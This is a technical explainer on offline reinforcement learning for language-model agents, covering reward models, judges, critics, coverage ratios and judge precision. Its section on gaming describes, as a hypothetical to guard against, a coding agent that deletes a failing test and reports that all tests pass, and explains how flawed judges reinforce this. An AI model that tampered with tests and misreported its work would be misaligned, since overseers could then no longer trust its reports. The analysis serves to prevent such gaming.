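# Language models as annotators, trajectory generators, critics and reward models in offline reinforcement learning for agents

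## Offline training of agents and the four supporting roles

Offline reinforcement learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed set of recorded experience, with no new trial and error during training. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the system tries something, receives a reward, adjusts and tries again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020), a tutorial that later papers still cite for the definition, takes its examples from medicine, customer dialogue and robotics. A hospital, for example, has years of treatment records but cannot let a half-trained program experiment on patients.

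Researchers have since applied the method to agents built on large language models. Such an agent reads a goal, picks an action such as a shell command or a click, reads the result, and picks again. The main objections to training these agents by trial and error are cost and disruption. *AgentBrew* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which trained an agent to use GitHub, Notion and PostgreSQL, cites API charges, rate limits and irreversible side effects on production data. Besides acting as the agent, a language model can support this kind of training by rewriting the labels on recordings, producing more recordings, scoring them for success, or estimating the value of a single step.

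### A trajectory and the log it belongs to

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's attempt at a task, with the goal, the reasoning, the actions and the observations. For example, suppose a coding agent is asked to make a date parser accept months written as words, because it crashes on "7 October 2026". The agent reasons that the parser probably splits on slashes, opens the file and gets its text back. It edits the parser and runs the tests; eleven pass and one fails. It reads the failing test, edits again, reruns the tests, sees all twelve pass and declares the task finished.

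In the notation of Lyu and colleagues, the state at step $t$ is the whole history so far, $s_t = (I, a_0, o_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$, where $I$ is the instruction. The action $a_t = (u_t, c_t)$ consists of reasoning $u_t$ and a tool call $c_t$, and the environment returns the observation $o_t$. Two attempts that leave the file in the same condition by different paths are therefore in different states. Past the first step or two, a log of text almost never contains the same state twice, so a model has to generalize from similar states.

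The policy, $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each possible action in each state. For a language-model agent, the policy is the model itself. The agent learns from a log, a fixed collection of trajectories produced by some other policy, which the literature calls the behaviour policy or logging policy. *A Survey on the Optimization of Large Language Model-based Agents* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists the usual sources of these trajectories: human experts, stronger language models, the agent's own exploration, and groups of agents working together. Logs often mix several of these sources, and the people who train on them may not know which source produced which trajectory.

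A reward $r_t$ is a number attached to a step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over the attempt, usually with later ones discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

In agent tasks the reward is often zero until the end. Wu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Post-training of LLMs for Code Generation With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, used a graded final reward for programs: +1 if all tests pass, −0.1 if any test fails, −0.5 if the program runs out of time, −0.6 if it has a runtime error and −1 if it does not compile. Many real applications have no such reward. An attempt ends when the agent announces completion or reaches a step limit, and Lyu and colleagues note that neither is evidence of success.

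### Offline, online and the ground between

In online training, the current policy collects data, an update changes the policy, and the updated policy collects more data. A common variant keeps old data in a buffer and learns from it too, but still collects more. In offline training, data collection ends before learning starts. Wu and colleagues, for instance, trained on human-written Python solutions from an existing corpus that already included their verdicts. With no sampling or test execution during training, each run of their 7-billion-parameter model took under 30 hours on a single graphics card.

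The finished policy still acts in the real environment when someone tests or deploys it. "Offline" can also describe evaluation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Mind2Web, a benchmark that compares an agent's predicted clicks with human ones on cached web pages. An agent can be trained offline and tested live, or the reverse.

Iterated offline training falls between offline and online training. A team freezes the policy, lets it attempt a batch of tasks, scores the resulting trajectories, adds them to the log, trains on the log, and repeats. Each round on its own is offline. *Agent Q* (2024) describes this pattern for web agents as building a growing dataset of high-quality trajectories.

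Some methods fall between offline and online training because the model writes a new step from a recorded history. *COBALT* (2026) cuts recorded coding attempts into partial trajectories, lets the model write only the next turn, and rewards that turn immediately. *SAPD* (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also lets the model write new next actions from recorded histories, but it does not execute them. Instead, it scores them using the probabilities that a second, fixed model assigns to the same words. Each training step ran at least 4.7 times faster than in the online equivalent. However, the histories still come from the log, and Diao and colleagues state that the method does not cover those the trained agent would encounter on its own.

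### Three ways to train a policy from a log

Filtered fine-tuning is the simplest. Some scorer accepts or rejects each trajectory, and the model learns to imitate the accepted ones. With $\mathcal{D}^+$ for the accepted set, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \in \mathcal{D}^+}\Big[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which falls as the model gives higher probability to the actions in the record. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) reads this as imitation with each trajectory weighted by its reward, and a weight of zero for failures. That explains why the method is so stable. A log-probability cannot rise above zero, so there is a limit to how far successes can pull the model. Pushing failures down has no such limit, and a model that trains on them carelessly can fall apart.

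The method discards every failed attempt, along with any good steps it contained, and copies every step of an accepted one, including detours. Lyu and colleagues tested it as a baseline, using a language model to decide which attempts to accept. A 32-billion-parameter model completed an average of 9.5% of tasks before training, 10.3% after training without the filter, and 12.3% after training with it. On Notion, however, completion fell from 3.6% before training to zero with the filter. The percentages are consistent with test sets of roughly 20 to 30 tasks per application, where a single task is worth about four percentage points, so none of these gaps should carry much weight.

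Preference training uses pairs. For the date parser, one attempt that works and one that does not make a pair, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on it without a separate reward model. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimism's Paradox*, set out the usual loss, where $y_w$ is the preferred response to the task $x$, $y_l$ the rejected one, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the starting model:

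$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

$\Delta(y)$ measures how much training has raised or lowered the probability of a response relative to the starting model. The loss falls when $\Delta$ increases for the preferred response relative to the rejected one, and a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the starting model. For agents, the pair can be two whole attempts or two versions of one step. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes states from expert trajectories and samples a single action at each from the model being trained. The model's own mistakes serve as the rejected actions, so the method does not need to run the agent in the environment.

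Training on pairs of successful and failed attempts has a problem that imitation does not. Two attempts at the date parser probably open the same file, run the same tests and differ only in the edit, so lowering the probability of the failed attempt also lowers the probability of the steps it shares with the good one. *Future Policy Approximation for Offline Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (Oh, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calls this gradient entanglement and found it much stronger in mathematical reasoning than in shorter texts such as film reviews. Its remedy estimates how training will change the model and reduces the penalty on failed attempts before it does harm. On seven mathematics benchmarks, DPO raised one small model's average from 38.8% to 47.9%, compared with 40.8% for plain fine-tuning and 51.8% for the remedy. On another model, DPO gained almost nothing (29.6% to 29.7%).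 These results come from single written solutions without an environment, and agent attempts could well suffer more because they share long openings.

Value-based training first learns what actions are worth. A value function $Q(s,a)$ estimates the return to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The learning rule moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the best value available from the next state $s'$,

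$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a'),$$

in practice by minimising the squared difference between the two sides. The policy then takes, or leans towards, the actions with high values. The attraction is recombination. Levine and colleagues imagine a robot that learns an onion-and-carrot soup from one recording with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. In the same way a good diagnosis from one failed repair can join a good edit from a different attempt.

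Wu and colleagues used a method related to filtered fine-tuning that keeps the failures and weights each recorded program by how far its reward lies above or below the average for the same problem. On competition-level problems, their 7-billion-parameter model solved 1.42% on the first try before training, 1.38% after ordinary fine-tuning and 2.67% with the weighting. On introductory problems, ordinary fine-tuning did better, solving 9.2% against 7.7% with the weighting. The competition-level scores are all very low, but it makes sense that training on failures helps more where the model seldom succeeds.

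### Outside the log, values are guesses

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) defines the support of a log at a given state as the set of actions that the log contains there with more than negligible frequency. Suppose that no recorded attempt replaces the date parser with a library function. A trained value function will still return a value for that action, since a neural network returns a number for any input, but no recorded outcome has corrected that value. *Optimality Inductive Biases and Agnostic Guidelines for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that such values can be arbitrarily wrong.

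Random error in the value estimates is a problem because training selects on it. The maximum in the value rule picks the action with the highest estimate, and when many actions are poorly known, that estimate is likely to be too high. An online learner would try the action, fail and lower the estimate, but an offline learner keeps it and uses it to estimate other values.

Imitation suffers too, for a different reason. A policy that copies a log well still makes occasional mistakes, and a mistake can put it in a state unlike any in the log, where further mistakes are more likely. Levine and colleagues give a bound in which the expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps can grow as $H^2\epsilon$ if the policy makes mistakes at rate $\epsilon$ on the log's states. If experts also label the states that the policy itself reaches, the growth is only $H\epsilon$. For a 30-step repair and a 1% error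 rate, those terms are 9 and 0.3. These are worst cases, but the gap widens with the length of the task, and agent tasks are long.

The field's standard answer is pessimism, which takes two main forms. One keeps the policy near the data, either by imitation or by penalizing movement away from a reference model, as $\beta$ does in DPO. *Agent Q* notes that filtered fine-tuning does this only implicitly, by limiting the number of training rounds. The other form lowers the estimated values of actions that have little data in the log, for example by training several estimators and subtracting a penalty where they disagree.

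An identity in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) explains why lowering values works. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $\hat r$ the learned one, $\hat\pi$ the policy trained on $\hat r$, and $\pi$ some good policy for comparison. Leaving aside a regularisation term, the shortfall of the trained policy is

$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r^* - \hat r] + \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[\hat r - r^*].$$

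The second expectation measures how much the learned reward overestimates the trained policy's behaviour. If $\hat r$ is a deliberate underestimate, that expectation cannot be positive. Any remaining loss then comes from the first expectation, which measures how much $\hat r$ underestimates the good policy. This is small where the log contains plenty of evidence about good behaviour.

That last condition is called coverage, the extent to which the log contains the goals and states a good policy would meet and the actions it would take. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, distinguish coverage of all candidate policies from coverage of a single one. Theorists measure coverage by comparing how often the target policy and the log visit the same states and actions. Methods without pessimism need much broader coverage. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024)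 proves that one misleading sample of a bad option can lead many preference-training methods to a very poor policy, even when the log covers the good options well. A pessimistic method discounts the bad option because one sample is weak evidence, so it can learn from a log that covers only good behaviour well.

Pessimistic training cannot make up for behaviour that is missing from the log. If every recorded repair patches the old parser, a cautious policy will patch the old parser. Ni and colleagues add that caution does more harm when the agent will keep learning after deployment, because an action whose probability training has pushed close to zero is hard to recover later. Sahoo and colleagues report that, of three models trained with increasing $\beta$, the most conservative did the most damage when they later optimised it against a learned reward. This is at most a hint, because they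 compared only three models and output diversity hardly differed between them, although a loss of diversity is supposed to explain the effect.

### The four roles on one task

*Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts the uses of language models in reinforcement learning into information processor, reward designer, decision-maker and generator. The decision-maker is the policy. For offline training, scoring needs to be divided further, because some training rules use a verdict on a whole attempt and others use an estimate for one step. These are the roles in the date-parser task, with the executable check added for comparison:

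| Role | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator | A recorded attempt | A new goal, a mark on each step, or a preference between two attempts |
| Trajectory generator, as teacher | The goal and the real repository | A new attempt with real observations |
| Trajectory generator, as simulator | The goal and the actions so far | Invented observations, such as the text a test run might print |
| Reward model | A complete attempt | A score for whether it succeeded |
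| Critic | The attempt up to some step, and a proposed action | The eventual reward to expect |
| Verifier (a program) | The final state of the repository | Pass or fail, from running the tests |

An annotator leaves the recorded tool calls and observations unchanged but edits the information attached to them, such as the goal. If an attempt to fix date handling failed on months written as words but happened to fix two-digit years, the annotator can relabel it with the goal it did reach. A generator adds new trajectories, either as a teacher, whose edits run against real code, or as a simulator, which predicts the test output. That prediction can be wrong without any sign of the error in the file. *Language Model Augmented Decision Transformer for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses simulation for control tasks such as robot arms. It fine-tunes a language model to predict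 the environment's dynamics and to reconstruct trajectories backwards from their final state, so that the new trajectories cover a wider range of states and actions while staying plausible.

Reward models, critics and verifiers are easy to confuse, but they respond differently when an agent cheats. Suppose the agent cannot make the last of twelve tests pass, so it deletes that test, reruns the suite and reports that all tests pass. A reward model scores the finished record. It may detect the deletion, or it may give a high score because of the agent's closing message. A general language model prompted to do this scoring is called a judge, and it can make the same mistake. A critic estimates the expected reward partway through the attempt. Before the deletion it might estimate 0.6, since an honest fix is still possible, and a good critic would lower that estimate sharply right after the deletion.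 A verifier runs its own copy of the twelve tests on the final code, regardless of what the agent reported, and returns a failure. It can still miss problems that its tests do not check for.

The literature uses these terms loosely. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) notes that reward models are often called verifiers, and it reserves another term for executable checks. It also distinguishes two kinds of step score that share the label "process reward model". One kind marks whether a step is correct in itself, which is an annotator's job. The other estimates how likely the step is to lead to a right answer, which is a critic's job. The two scores can differ. For example, opening the right file with one step left before the limit is correct but has almost no value.

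### How gaming enters offline training

Gaming means earning a high score by exploiting the scorer's errors instead of doing the task. It can occur in offline training in two ways, even though the policy can't test the scorer in a live loop.

Selecting training data with a flawed scorer can reinforce cheating. For example, among thousands of recorded attempts at coding tasks, a few may delete a test that their code fails, even though the behaviour policy was never trained to do so. A judge that relies on the agent's closing message accepts those attempts, and filtered fine-tuning then makes the agent more likely to delete tests. The damage is worst on hard tasks, because when no recorded attempt succeeded legitimately, every accepted attempt is a scoring error. An annotator introduces the same error into DPO when it prefers the wrong attempt in a pair, and a simulator creates it by reporting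 that broken code passes.

Drift can occur even without a bad recording. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that, for learned rewards in general, optimisation changes what the policy produces and can move it onto outputs that were rare or absent in the data, where the data did little to constrain the learned reward. This is the second expectation in the identity above, and it grows because training searches for actions with a high $\hat r$. Diao and colleagues found a version of this problem in agents without a live environment. Repeating the same action could earn a high score from the scoring model's probabilities, so they added penalties for repeated actions and malformed commands, which a program can compute from the recorded history. Measuring how often either kind of gaming occurs requires comparing scores with true outcomes.

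The main risk depends on the training rule. Filtered fine-tuning mostly imitates the log, so its main danger is bad selection. Value-based training is prone to drift because it is designed to maximize estimated value. DPO is vulnerable to both. Its loss depends only on the relative probability of the two responses in a pair, so both probabilities can fall together, and the lost probability then has to go to responses that appear in no pair.

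Collecting data in repeated rounds restores the online feedback loop, with a longer delay. If the first round taught the policy to delete tests, the second round's log contains more deletions, and the same judge accepts them again. By the third round the policy has in effect been probing the judge, even though each training run used a frozen file. New rounds also add real observations from states the current policy reaches, where old estimates are least reliable, which no amount of pessimism can provide. Whether new rounds correct the scorer's errors or multiply them depends largely on what scores the new attempts. A verifier with tests the agent cannot reach records each deletion as a failure, while a judge that missed the first deletion will most likely accept the next.

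## Finding out what the recorded data lacks

Before choosing a role for a language model, a team needs to know what its log lacks, which it can find out mostly by counting what the log contains. Generating new attempts with a strong model wastes money if the log already holds hundreds of good ones that nobody has scored, and a better scorer won't produce a success on a task that every attempt failed.

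A hypothetical log contains 400 coding tasks with ten attempts at each, or 4,000 trajectories in total. On 300 ordinary tasks, such as the date parser, 30% of attempts succeed, giving 900 successes. On the other 100 tasks, which are hard, 5% succeed, giving 50. The log does not record which attempts succeeded, so the team that owns it does not know these figures at the start.

### What to count

The team can start by measuring success per task on a sample that people check by hand. The checkers should look at the final state of the repository and ignore the agent's closing message. The team should also sample ordinary and hard tasks separately. Among 100 attempts picked at random from the whole log, about 25 would come from hard tasks. At a 5% success rate, there is a 28% chance that none of those 25 succeeded, and the team would then wrongly conclude that the hard tasks have no successes.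 A sample of 200 hard attempts would contain about ten successes and estimate the rate to within roughly three percentage points. The team should keep the checkers' verdicts, because any automatic scorer will need to be tested against them.

An average success rate doesn't show how many tasks have no successes. Fifty successes can come from at most 50 of the 100 hard tasks, so at least half have none. If every hard task had the same 5% chance of success per attempt, about 60 would have none. If all the successes came from five easier tasks in the group, 95 would have none. To estimate the number, the checkers can choose their 200 hard-task attempts by taking all ten from each of 20 tasks, although this makes the estimated average less precise if successes cluster in a few tasks.

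Real logs can be worse than the invented one. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts by a 1.5-billion-parameter model early in training and found that 96.5% failed and that 85.6% of the groups of attempts at the same task contained no success. Wu and colleagues used a corpus with between 0 and 27,000 solutions per problem. Their training rule compares correct and incorrect programs for the same problem, so it drops every problem without a correct solution, and these are typically the hardest.

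Failed attempts at such tasks are worth reading before discarding them. In the failed attempts that Zhang and colleagues studied, human annotators and a strong language model judged 72.2% of the actions informative, though a command could count just by running properly. Reading the attempts can still show what kind of help a task needs, since an agent that found the bug but made a bad edit needs different help from one that never opened the right file.

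To find actions that were never tried, the team can list the types of action in the log, such as opening a file, running one test or searching the version history, and compare the list with what a competent programmer does on the same tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes an automatic version, which measures the distance from a proposed action to its nearest neighbours in the log. According to the book, real systems need to make this comparison within similar states. For example, any coding log contains many edits, but it may contain few edits to a configuration file straight after a failed import.

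A log can lack bad actions too. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) gives the example of a game with lava, where a log of only successful runs never shows what happens to an agent that walks into the lava. The researchers therefore mixed in failures and timeouts. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026), about a third of the log is expert trajectories and the rest comes from imitating agents. Around 25% of the imitators' attempts failed, so failures make up roughly a sixth of the log.

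The team can find goals missing from the log by comparing the log's tasks with the requests it expects after deployment. For example, users might ask for changes to documentation when the log contains only bug fixes. Some recorded attempts may have reached a missing goal by accident, and *AgentHER* (2026) relabels failed attempts with the goals they reached this way.

Finally, the team should count the trajectories without any label and ask why they have none. If users report only failures, the labelled trajectories are not a fair sample of the rest. In the invented log, all 4,000 trajectories lack a label. Even with a perfect scorer, hard tasks would make up only about 5% of the accepted trajectories (50 of 950), compared with 25% of the log. Filtered fine-tuning would therefore give the agent the least practice on hard tasks, which it fails most often.

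### The coverage ratio

Theorists summarise missing behaviour in one number, the coverage ratio, which they call the concentrability coefficient. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

$$C^\star = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^\star(s,a)}{d^{b}(s,a)}.$$

Here $d^\star(s,a)$ is the share of the best policy's steps in which it takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later steps discounted. The denominator $d^{b}(s,a)$ is the share of the log's records with the same state and action. The formula takes the maximum ratio, so one badly covered action sets the value for the whole log. That value is 1 if the log matches the best policy exactly, in which case imitation may be enough, and infinite if the log lacks anything the best policy does. The same formula works for any other target policy.

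The simplest theorem that Chen and colleagues give concerns a single choice among $A$ actions, with a log of $N$ past choices and their noisy rewards. A pessimistic learner picks the action with the highest average recorded reward after subtracting a penalty for having few records. Provided that $N \ge 8C^\star\log(2/\delta)$, the reward it loses compared with the best action is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no more than

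$$4\sqrt{\frac{C^\star \log(4A/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The bound takes this form because, with a ratio of $C^\star$, only about $N/C^\star$ records concern the best action, and the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of records averaged. A ratio four times as large therefore doubles the bound, and reversing that increase takes four times as many records.

For tasks with many steps, the number of records needed for a given accuracy also grows in proportion to $C^\star$, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. The bound also depends on the number of distinct states, which is extremely large for agents that read text. It is therefore a useful guide to how error depends on $C^\star$, but its absolute figures are not useful for these agents.

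In an example from the same monograph, two actions have average rewards of 1 and 0, and the log contains a single record of the bad action. A learner without the penalty loses at least 0.075 in expected reward, however long the log is.

To see the ratio at work, take all the states in which a test run has just failed. Suppose a good target policy reruns the failing test on its own in 20% of visits, while the log contains that action in 0.5%. If the policy and the log reach such states equally often, the ratio is 20/0.5 = 40. The team now replaces a tenth of the log with trajectories that take the action half the time. The action's share becomes

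$$0.9 \times 0.5\% + 0.1 \times 50\% = 5.45\%,$$

and the ratio falls to 20/5.45, or about 3.7. For a sense of scale, put both ratios into the single-choice bound with 4,000 records, ten actions and 95% confidence. The bound falls from 1.03 to 0.31. Average rewards in that theorem lie between 0 and 1, so a bound of 1.03 guarantees nothing.

The gain is large because the action was very rare. Everything else in the log loses up to a tenth of its share, which can raise other ratios by about 11%. Another action may then have the maximum ratio, so a second replacement of the same size would probably bring a smaller gain.

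*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that when the ratio is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that produced the log. Strong assumptions about the form of the value function generally don't solve the problem. *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory, cites a case in which, even with such assumptions, the number of records needed grows exponentially with the number of steps. These are worst-case results. A pretrained language model may well identify rerunning one test as sensible even if the log contains no example of it, but the log then provides no evidence on whether rerunning the test helps in this environment.

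Nobody can compute the ratio exactly for a real agent, since the best policy is unknown. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, suggests estimating it for a candidate policy. A classifier learns to distinguish the candidate's state-action pairs from the log's, and its probabilities give each recorded pair a weight $w$, which estimates the ratio for that pair. The effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, is the number of equally weighted records that would be as useful as the log for judging the candidate. An effective size of 500 from 10,000 records means that 95% of the data is irrelevant to the candidate. As a rule of thumb, Steier recommends an effective size of at least 200, a 99th-percentile weight of at most 30, and a test of how well the data covers the model's input features.

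Those two thresholds would miss the gap in the example. With 4,000 recorded visits to the failed-test states, the effective size before the replacement is about 463. The 99th-percentile weight is 0.8, because only 0.5% of the records have the weight of 40. Steier calls the thresholds practical defaults and also computes the largest weight, which is more useful for agents because a decisive action may be rare. Steier takes the candidate's pairs from a learned model of the environment, whose errors would enter the estimate. A few dozen real attempts by a person or a strong model are a safer reference.

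### From gap to role

Only trajectory generators add new combinations of actions and observations. Annotators, critics and reward models get more out of the attempts already recorded. Grigsby, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *VLM Q-Learning* that plain imitation cannot beat the best strategy in its training data, but a policy can do so by imitating only the actions a critic rates highly.

| Gap in the log | Role to try | What it contributes |
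|---|---|---|
| Attempts without a verdict | Reward model | A success score for each attempt |
| Missing goals that some attempt reached by accident | Annotator | New goals for existing attempts |
| Good and bad steps under a single verdict | Annotator | A mark on each step, or preferences between attempts |
| Good steps scattered across different attempts | Critic | Value estimates that let the policy combine them |
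| Actions never tried, or tasks whose failures contain nothing useful | Trajectory generator, as teacher | New actions with real observations |
| Missing actions that are too costly or risky to try for real | Trajectory generator, as simulator | New actions with invented observations, which may be wrong |

The attempts in the invented log first need verdicts on whether they succeeded. Good verdicts would recover most of the 950 successes. If the hard tasks are all equally hard, about 60 of them will still have no successful attempt. The choice of an annotator, a critic or a teacher for those tasks depends on what their 600 failed attempts contain.

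The table does not show how much generated data to add. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (Verma, Tec and colleagues, 2026) bounds the number of steps an agent needs to finish a task when its training data mixes real and generated trajectories. One term of the bound grows as the tasks in the mixture become less like those the agent will face. Another grows when training puts most of its weight on a few good trajectories, because this reduces the effective sample size. Adding many successful generated trajectories can therefore do harm if they come from the wrong kind of task.

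Some problems have causes other than missing data. The log may be out of date. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists changes in users or in the logging policy among the reasons a policy improves on the dataset and then fails after deployment. The data may also be fine, but the model may be unable to represent the right values. Steier notes that pessimism does not help in this case, because the error does not show up as uncertainty, and that the remedy is a better model.

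A log can also cover the right actions but record them under the wrong harness. A harness is the software that gives the model its tools and returns their output, and each one has its own commands and formats. Grigsby and colleagues describe models that seem to understand a task but fail because they cannot write an action the environment accepts.

Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured how much the harness matters. They collected attempts under four coding harnesses, trained an 8-billion-parameter model offline on 5,543 of them, from 183 tasks that had both successes and failures, and tested it on 500 other tasks. Averaged over six versions of the model, the solve rate was 2.14% under the harness Aider and 9.27% under OpenHands. The two main training variants raised the average over the four harnesses by an estimated 0.48 and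 0.77 percentage points. Under a fifth harness, absent from the log, the changes were −0.03 and +0.13 points, neither distinguishable from zero. Refreshing the log halfway through training with attempts by the partly trained model made no clear difference under the fifth harness either. The model solved few tasks under any harness, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement carrying over to the new one.

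A team whose log mixes harnesses should therefore repeat the counts for each harness. A task with ten successes under OpenHands and none under Aider looks well covered in the total, but an agent that will run under Aider has no successful example of it. A teacher working under Aider could supply one. If the two harnesses have closely matching tools, it might be cheaper to write a program that translates the recorded commands and observations.

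## Scoring recorded trajectories with a reward model

The 4,000 coding attempts in the invented log aren't labeled as successes or failures, so the team first uses a language model as a reward model to score them. In filtered fine-tuning, accepting a failed attempt trains the agent to fail the same way, while rejecting a successful one removes one training example. Precision (the share of accepted attempts that succeeded) therefore usually matters more than recall (the share of successes that the scorer accepts).

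### Prompted judges and trained models

The prompt for a judge contains the goal, some version of the record, and instructions for the verdict. Agent records are long, and judge designs differ mainly in what they leave out. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTREWARDBENCH*, compared three designs for agents that operate a web browser:

- Agent Eval Refine shows the judge the agent's reasoning and actions plus the final page, as a screenshot or a written caption.
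- NNetNav has a language model summarise how the pages changed during the attempt. The judge rates the attempt from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success.
- The researchers' own simplified judge reads the reasoning, the actions and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which is a text outline of the page's structure. It reports whether the agent succeeded, caused side effects or repeated itself.

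For the date parser, the equivalent of the final page would be the finished code with the changes marked and the output of the last test run.

A trained reward model learns from attempts whose outcomes are already known. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, some of these models return only a number, while others write a critique and derive the score from it. If every training attempt has a label $y$, 1 for success and 0 for failure, the model outputs a probability of success $r$ and training minimises the binary cross-entropy

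$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[y \log r + (1-y)\log(1-r)\big].$$

A score of 0.9 costs 0.11 if the attempt succeeded and 2.30 if it failed, so confident errors dominate the loss. If the labels only say which of two attempts is better, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry loss, where $R(\tau)$ is the model's score for attempt $\tau$, $\tau^+$ is the preferred attempt and $\tau^-$ the rejected one:

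$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(\tau^+) - R(\tau^-)\big)\big].$$

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score would leave it unchanged, so a given score does not by itself mean success. Even on a task where every attempt failed, the model still ranks one of them first. A team that wants to filter attempts by score therefore has to find a threshold using attempts with known outcomes.

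Liu and colleagues report that, in some reasoning settings, reward models that write a critique typically outperform those that output only a number when both are built on the same language model, but they are slower. Many reward models, especially those that output only a number, also lose accuracy when the difficulty of the tasks or the format of the reasoning changes. In the invented log, most known successes will come from ordinary tasks, so a reward model trained on them may do worse on hard tasks.

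### Accuracy on web agents

Lù and colleagues built their benchmark from 1,302 attempts by four agents at 351 web tasks. An expert from a team of six labelled each attempt. A second annotator also labelled one agent's attempts at one group of tasks, and the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time. The most precise of the 12 judges, GPT-4o reading the accessibility tree, reached 69.8% precision, so about three in ten of the attempts it accepted had failed.

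The benchmarks' own scoring rules were more precise but missed many successes. In one task, the agent must name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. The rule accepts only the exact answer "Acadia National Park", so an agent that gives the park's name in a full sentence fails.

*To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested newer judges against the same kind of expert labels. Each judge received the goal and, for every step, the web address, the action and up to 400 characters of reasoning. The study compared judges that write text, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus, with decision models, which produce scores that are converted into verdicts using a threshold.

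| Scorer | Year | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 2025 | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshot | 2025 | 69.4% | 76.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, accessibility tree | 2025 | 64.3% | 89.8% |
| NNetNav | 2025 | 52.5% | 82.4% |
| Benchmarks' own rules | 2025 | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| Text-writing judges (range) | 2026 | 77–89% | 35–65% |
| Kev-4B, decision model | 2026 | 65.3% | 88.0% |
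| pplx-decider 1.2, decision model | 2026 | 77.4% | 70.7% |
| Jev 1.14, decision model | 2026 | 87.5% | 53.3% |

The newer text-writing judges are much more cautious. Like the hand-written rules, they now have high precision but miss many successes. It is less clear that they are better overall. The highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) in the 2026 comparison was 75.0%, with a 95% interval from 67.9% to 81.1%, and GPT-4o had 75.9% a year earlier. F1 depends on the threshold for counting a trajectory as a success. The chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure, which does not depend on the threshold, was about 0.92 for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.93 for Opus. A team using such a judge can adjust the threshold to favor precision or recall somewhat.

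Side effects remain hard for judges to detect. When Lù and colleagues asked a GPT-4o mini judge to flag them, at most 7.2% of its warnings were correct. The decision models of 2026 reached F1 scores between 6.5% and 35.3%. Deleting a failing test is a side effect, so a coding team can't rely on a general judge to notice when an agent does it.

### From recall to precision

A published precision figure does not carry over to another log, because precision depends on how often the agent succeeds. Let $p$ be the share of attempts that succeed, $R$ the judge's recall and $F$ its false-positive rate, the share of failed attempts that it accepts. Out of $N$ attempts, the judge accepts $pRN$ successes and $(1-p)FN$ failures. Dividing the accepted successes by everything accepted gives

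$$\text{precision} = \frac{pR}{pR + (1-p)F}.$$

Suppose the team's judge has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.12. These values are realistic, since the GPT-4o figures imply a false-positive rate of 0.12 if a quarter of the test attempts succeeded.

| | Ordinary tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 30% | 5% |
| Successes accepted | 720 of 900 | 40 of 50 |
| Failures accepted | 252 of 2,100 | 114 of 950 |
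| Precision | 74% | 26% |

The judge is equally good in both columns, but nearly three quarters of the trajectories it accepts on the hard tasks are failures, and those are the tasks where the team most needs new successes. A team that checked only the judge's precision over the whole log, which is 67%, would miss this problem.

The judge's errors have the worst effect on tasks with no successful attempts. If the hard tasks are all equally hard, there are about 60 such tasks, and the judge would accept about 72 of their 600 failed attempts. If its errors were independent, about 43 of the 60 tasks would have at least one accepted attempt and look solved.

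Rearranging the formula shows how good a judge would have to be:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{R}{F}.$$

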